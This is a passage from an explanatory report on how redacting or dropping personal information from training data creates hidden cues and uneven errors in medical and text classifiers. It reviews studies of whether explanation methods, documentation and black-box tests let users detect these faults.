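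Redaction lowers accuracy on the same slice by 9 points, for a different reason. The model trained on redacted messages treats DATE, a placeholder inserted in step 4, as a sign of a side effect, and ordinary messages don't contain it. When the clinic redacts the test messages too, this model sorts 84% of side-effect messages correctly, more than the original model managed with the full text.

Neither model should sort the clinic's ordinary messages. Redacting every incoming message would recover the 84%, but the model still couldn't tell when a symptom began. A better next attempt is to replace names with invented ones and shift all the dates in a message by the same amount. This keeps the intervals between dates and removes the placeholders. The clinic should then run the same six steps on the new data.

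### Cheaper versions of the test

Training on five datasets with five seeds each takes 25 runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The developer can begin with tests that need no training, such as running an existing model on original and redacted inputs. These tests show how the model performs on redacted inputs, but not how training on them would change it.

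Another way to reduce the number of training runs is to train only the original model with several seeds and the others once, assuming that all the models' scores vary equally between seeds. This takes the clinic 9 runs instead of 25 and raises the threshold for the side-effect slice from 4.4 points to about 9.1. The clinic would still detect the 18-point loss from dropping but would narrowly miss the 9-point loss from redaction.

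A smaller model can stand in for the large one, but it may understate the harm, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further. A simple classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model takes even less compute but can miss shortcuts that fine-tuned models learn. Larson and Leach's best such classifier reached 96.0% on their corrected data, close to the 96.5% of their most accurate fine-tuned model. When the codes were removed from the test pages, it lost only 0.6 points while the fine-tuned image models lost 3.1 to 4.8, so a developer who tested only the classifier would have underestimated how much the codes mattered.

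### When the original data must stay in a secure setting

If the rules allow the redacted data to leave the secure environment, the developer can train the redacted and dropped models outside, then bring them in for testing on the original messages. The original model and the random-drop control need real identifiers, so they must be trained inside. If computing power there is scarce, the developer can replace the random-drop control with one trained outside on the redacted copy, minus 3,000 random messages. This substitute measures the effect of losing 3,000 messages only in redacted data, so the developer should compare it with the redacted model.

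Models trained on the originals can reproduce names and addresses from their training data, so these models and the predictions for each message should stay where the originals are kept. The developer should take out only totals for each model and slice, and leave out very small slices. MedDeID excludes any result based on fewer than five notes or five identifiers. If a reader could work out a hidden slice by subtracting the other slices from the published total, the developer should hide a second slice or merge the two.

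Any language model that helps rewrite or grade messages in steps 4 and 5 must also run inside or have approval to receive the data. The developer can write and debug the code outside, using messages with invented names, and can settle the slices and thresholds before the first run on real data.

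## What users of the finished model can detect

The clinic found the faults in its models because it still had the original messages. Most users have only the model. A hospital that buys software for reading chest films usually doesn't know whether the developer redacted the training data, dropped part of it or left it unchanged. Its chance of finding a fault depends largely on knowing what to look for.

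### Explanation methods and hidden cues

Explanation methods are meant to show why a trained model gave a particular answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods can reveal a cue that the user doesn't expect. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

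To build models with such faults, they altered the training images in three datasets: hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They marked the images of one class only, using a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. Redacting a name with a black box leaves a mark much like the tag, and blurring in photographs is closer to the background blur.

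They then checked that each model really depended on its mark, using what they call the spurious score. It starts with images that lack the mark and that the model does not assign to the linked class $j$. The score is the share of these images that the model moves to class $j$ when someone adds the mark:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\Pr\big[f(x+\text{mark})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and class. The experiment therefore says little about models that depend on a mark only partly, which redaction probably produces more often.

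They tested three families of explanation method:

- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affect a prediction. The four versions in the study all use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". The user supplies images that contain the concept.
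- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. It requires the training data, so most users cannot run it.

The heatmaps worked fairly well for a tag on the hand X-rays that the researchers already knew about. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, where 1 means identical, was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for background blur. But the heatmaps of models that did not use the tag also highlighted it to some extent, so a bright spot on a tag does not prove that the model uses it.

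Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and only when someone tested for those marks. Tests for the bones that radiologists examine gave similar results for faulty and sound models. The researchers also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes concepts by itself, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

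### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that a model might rely on irrelevant signals and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

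| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not clearly reject the faulty models with any explanation method. Explanations made them a little more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants who were warned rejected the faulty models only when they saw concept-based explanations, and only for visible marks. A warning without an explanation did not change the ratings of the faulty models, but it lowered the ratings of the sound ones.

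A user who doesn't know that the developer redacted the data is in the same position as the study's group that got no warning. If the developer states that black boxes cover the names, the user knows which concept to test. The study used dog photographs, and a radiologist would probably be more suspicious of a hospital tag than most people would be of a stripe behind a dog.

### Disputes about the measures

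The evidence that heatmaps fail to warn an unsuspecting user is weaker than the evidence from the user study. It compares the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on images without the mark. If the two look alike, the user has no reason for concern. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues describe values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods did give different heatmaps for the two models. The main results do not include a comparison of two sound models, which would show how much of the difference came from the mark.

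Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticize the measures more broadly. They found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known mark, almost as high as the 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images have a similarity close to 0, so the score for noise probably depends a lot on how the noise is made and on the size of the images.

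Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test. They trained 100 models that relied on a mark and 100 that didn't, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. They tested the classifier on explanations from models it had not seen, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. When the mark was a small square in the corner, accuracy was 0.80 with heatmaps, 0.89 with influential training examples and 0.72 with concepts. Pure noise gave 0.51, as expected.

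The explanations therefore contain a lot of information about the fault, even when the picture lacks the mark. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see this information. Their classifier learned to recognize it from 140 models with known faults, and a user with one model has no such set to learn from. Their results are compatible with the user study.

*Right for the Wrong Reason* is more encouraging. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the X-rays with the disease. The test X-rays contained the mark in the same proportion, so accuracy rose with the share of marked X-rays and did not reveal that the networks relied on the mark.

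They measured how many of the mark's pixels were among the 10% that an explanation rated most important. Gradient-based heatmaps did poorly, as in the earlier study, and one gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the mark. SHAP, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the prediction, did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the thin lines. The most consistent method was Attri-Net, a network that maps the evidence for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps. Users cannot add this method to a finished model, because the developer has to build the model that way.

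The study by Sun and colleagues supports using SHAP to look for a visible mark, but it does not show that an unsuspecting radiologist would notice such a fault. They conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably find these faults, but they scored the explanations against marks whose position they knew, counted only films on which the mark changed the prediction, and had no human participants.

Even an accurate heatmap can be hard to interpret. Sourget and colleagues found that a heatmap for glaucoma can point to the correct part of the eye while the network uses the wrong feature there. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses a network that relied on the left and right markers on chest films. The markers appeared in the explanation in exactly the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs. Only someone who knew where the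 films came from and what radiologists look at could tell that the cloudy areas were evidence and that relying on the markers was a fault.

Some newer methods identify possible cues automatically. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches the internal representations of a finished image model without any labels for the cue. Suppressing the directions it found substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on two standard datasets. *ShortKit-ML* combines more than 20 detection methods for medical images. In its tests on chest X-rays, several methods together gave more stable evidence than any one alone. Both need access to the model's internal representations, which a company that sells predictions over the internet may not provide.

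### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies suggest that an explanation helps people if it shows the faulty cue and can harm them if it shows something else. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, below the 94.8% that a model would get by predicting that everyone passes.

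One study showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates, along with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant information, such as overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. Participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 43% mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. No participant fully identified how the model worked.

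The researchers deliberately left out the information that would have exposed the model, such as each feature's importance. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five common explanation displays, including SHAP, on biased models. The better non-expert users understood a model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Redesigning a display to make it clearer also increased the bias people perceived. A user who receives a polished dashboard should therefore check whether it shows which features the model uses.

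*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations designed to show social bias, in an experiment on parole decisions. The researchers could not access the software that produced the risk scores, so they made the explanations with a random-number generator. The experiment therefore tests how people react to such explanations, not whether a real explanation would find a real fault.

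Experts may gain little from heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

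Visible mistakes can also make people reject correct answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that first detect human-readable concepts and then predict a label from them. When users could not correct the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied their odds of following a correct prediction by 0.72. If 90% of people follow a correct prediction when every concept is right, about 71% would follow it when four are wrong. A stray placeholder might likewise make users distrust an otherwise good answer.

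### Why dropping is harder to notice

Redaction often leaves a mark in the training data that the model can reproduce or react to. Dropping examples leaves no mark and only reduces what the model learns about some people or topics, which a user cannot easily distinguish from the ordinary limits of a model.

| What the developer did | What a user may notice | What the model alone doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
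| Masks or typed placeholders in text | "___", PERSON or missing words in the model's writing | How much worse the model is at handling names and dates |
| Boxes or blurring in images | Predictions that change when the user adds the same mark | How well the model would do without redaction |
| Surrogates | Very little, because an invented phone number looks real | Whether a wrong detail comes from the training data |
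| Dropping | More errors for some groups or topics | Whether these cases are hard, were always rare, or were dropped |

Stray placeholders are the easiest symptom to see. At the rates Furukawa and Oprea measured, and assuming the answers are independent, a user who made ten requests involving personal details would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one placeholder from the medical model and about an 81% chance from the legal one. A model that outputs only a label or a score cannot show this symptom.

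Users can also detect uneven errors, but only if they have correct answers to compare with, and they cannot identify the cause from the errors alone. The clinic's model trained without the sensitive messages did 28.5 points worse on side effects than on the other categories, but the model trained on all the original messages also did 10.4 points worse. A user who has only the first model cannot tell how much of its gap came from dropping the sensitive messages, because side effects may be hard to recognize anyway.

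For one of the hospital's chest films without a black box, a model that relies on the boxes and one trained after dropping the sensitive films can give the same estimate. If the film's findings imply a 50% chance of disease, both estimate 31%. If a user adds a box to the film, the model that relies on boxes should raise its estimate to about 64%, because 37% of the training films with a box came from diseased patients. The other model never saw a box in training, so it learned no link between boxes and disease, though the unfamiliar black patch may still affect its estimate.

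Users have no equivalent test for dropping, because they can't insert a missing example into a finished model. They have to guess which groups or topics the developer may have lost and test each one. Long notes and other examples that tend to contain many names and dates are a good place to start.

In these cases, the user can compare the purchased model with another company's model on the same inputs, or with a small model trained on local records. If the comparison model sorts 78% of the side-effect messages correctly and the purchased model only 62%, the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the purchased model's errors. But the two models will differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping sensitive examples caused the worse result. Isolating the effect of dropping requires the original data and the controls from the clinic's test.

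### What to ask the developer

Documentation can answer questions that no test of the finished model can. A datasheet describes how a dataset came about and how its creators processed it. A model card describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, and release notes for a dataset list what changed between versions. For removed content, a user should ask:

- which types of information the developer removed, and whether by masking, replacing or dropping;
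- what the marks look like, including the exact text of placeholders and the colour, size and position of boxes;
- what share of the examples the developer altered or dropped, by source, language and group of people;
- the recall and precision of the detector on a sample of the data;
- whether users should redact their own inputs before giving them to the model.

Some research datasets come with much of the information about how their text was redacted or filtered. The page for CXR-PRO has a warning that its tool removed words from some reports, and the published description of Dolma includes the numbers of identifiers above which pages were dropped. A hospital can look up such details if its supplier names its datasets.

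Commercial developers disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make large general-purpose models on how much they publish. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index changed its questions and added new companies in 2025, so the decline may overstate how much disclosure worsened. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies also tended to score poorly on personal information in their data in 2023 and 2024.

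*California Civil Code section 3111* required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists some of the required items, including the number of data points and whether the datasets contain personal information. Web datasets nearly always contain personal information, so that last disclosure gives a user little to test.

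OpenAI writes in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information and that some may remain, but it does not name the steps. Anthropic writes in its *Model Training Notice* that some of the material it gathers will incidentally contain personal information. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that the California law allows estimates and general descriptions, and expects other developers to disclose about as little. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), Goodwin also expects many developers to base their disclosures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

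The European Union requires a separate summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It twice mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" without explaining them. OpenAI lists keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers in the form's section on illegal content, but the form has no section on personal data.

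"Filtering" could mean masking an email address or dropping the page that contains it. OpenAI had earlier described a tool for masking personal information in training data, so masking is a reasonable guess for some of the text. But users can't tell from the summary whether to look for stray placeholders or missing topics.

### Tests that need only the model

A user who knows the mark can calculate a version of the spurious score with a few hundred clean inputs and no access to the model's internals. Suppose a hospital learns that the developer covered names with a black box in the upper left corner. It takes 300 films without a box that the model classifies as healthy and adds the box to each. The model now classifies 45 of them as diseased, a score of 0.15. When the hospital moves the box to a different corner, 6 predictions change. The difference suggests that the model has linked a box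 in the upper left corner to disease, because a box that changed predictions only by being unfamiliar should change about as many in either corner.

Counting changed predictions misses smaller shifts. *RoentMod* describes a way to measure them, developed for a system that adds artificial signs of disease to real chest X-rays. Because models scale their probabilities differently, the researchers converted each predicted probability into a percentile of the model's predictions for a large set of films, then compared the percentiles before and after the change. If a box typically moves a film from the 40th to the 60th percentile, the hospital has a problem even if few films cross the threshold for a diagnosis.

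In a widely used collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches appear mainly next to benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) reports that inserting a patch into malignant images that a classifier had judged correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. The researchers then used automatically discovered concepts, such as "orange circular marker", to find 83.4% of the images with patches. They removed these images and retrained the last stage of the classifier, but the error rate fell only to 59.9%.

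If the developer doesn't describe the redaction mark, the user can try common ones, such as black, white and grey boxes in each corner of an image, or "___", "[NAME]", "PERSON" and "DATE" in a text. This will miss unusual marks that the user doesn't think to try. If adding a mark to 300 inputs changes none of their predicted classes, that mark probably changes the class of fewer than 1% of inputs.

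A model with a low score can still be damaged, because it may perform worse on text without the mark. In the clinic's test, adding DATE moved only 6% of ordinary messages into the side-effect category. Adebayo and colleagues call a model sound if this figure is below 10%, yet this model was 9 points worse at recognizing side effects in unredacted messages.

Users can check whether a model learned from redacted data and depends on the redaction marks by redacting some of their own labelled inputs. Redaction removes information, so it should not normally improve the model's performance, and an improvement is a strong sign of this dependence. The clinic's redacted model, for example, did better on redacted side-effect messages than on unaltered ones. Users can also apply the first screen that Ravuru and Srivastava run on training data. To do this, users take texts that contain a cue but have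 a different label from the one associated with it, and compare how often the model predicts the cue's label for them and for texts without the cue.

### Testing on local data

Users should test the model on a labelled sample of the inputs it will process, whatever its documentation says. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* recommends testing in the intended population, choosing the subgroups in advance, and continuing to monitor the model once it is in use. It also cites a study in which doctors became significantly less accurate when using a deliberately biased model, so users should not count on doctors to catch a model's mistakes.

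A local test needs enough cases in each subgroup. If a hospital has 50 films of diseased patients from portable machines and the model finds the disease in 80% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. A test this size can reveal a model that fails badly on portable films, but not one that is 5 points worse. The hospital should also compare the average predicted probability with the actual rate of disease, which in the film example would expose a model that relied only on the box.

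Testing a model on local data can reveal that it relies on a false cue only if the cue differs between the training data and the local population. The 2026 paper on opaque scientific models makes this point about validation in general: if a false cue agrees with the label everywhere, a model that uses it makes the same predictions as one that uses the real evidence. Redaction marks usually differ, because a hospital's own films show names where the training films had boxes. That difference disappears if the hospital redacts its films in the same way before testing, or tests on films from the public collection the developer used to train the model.
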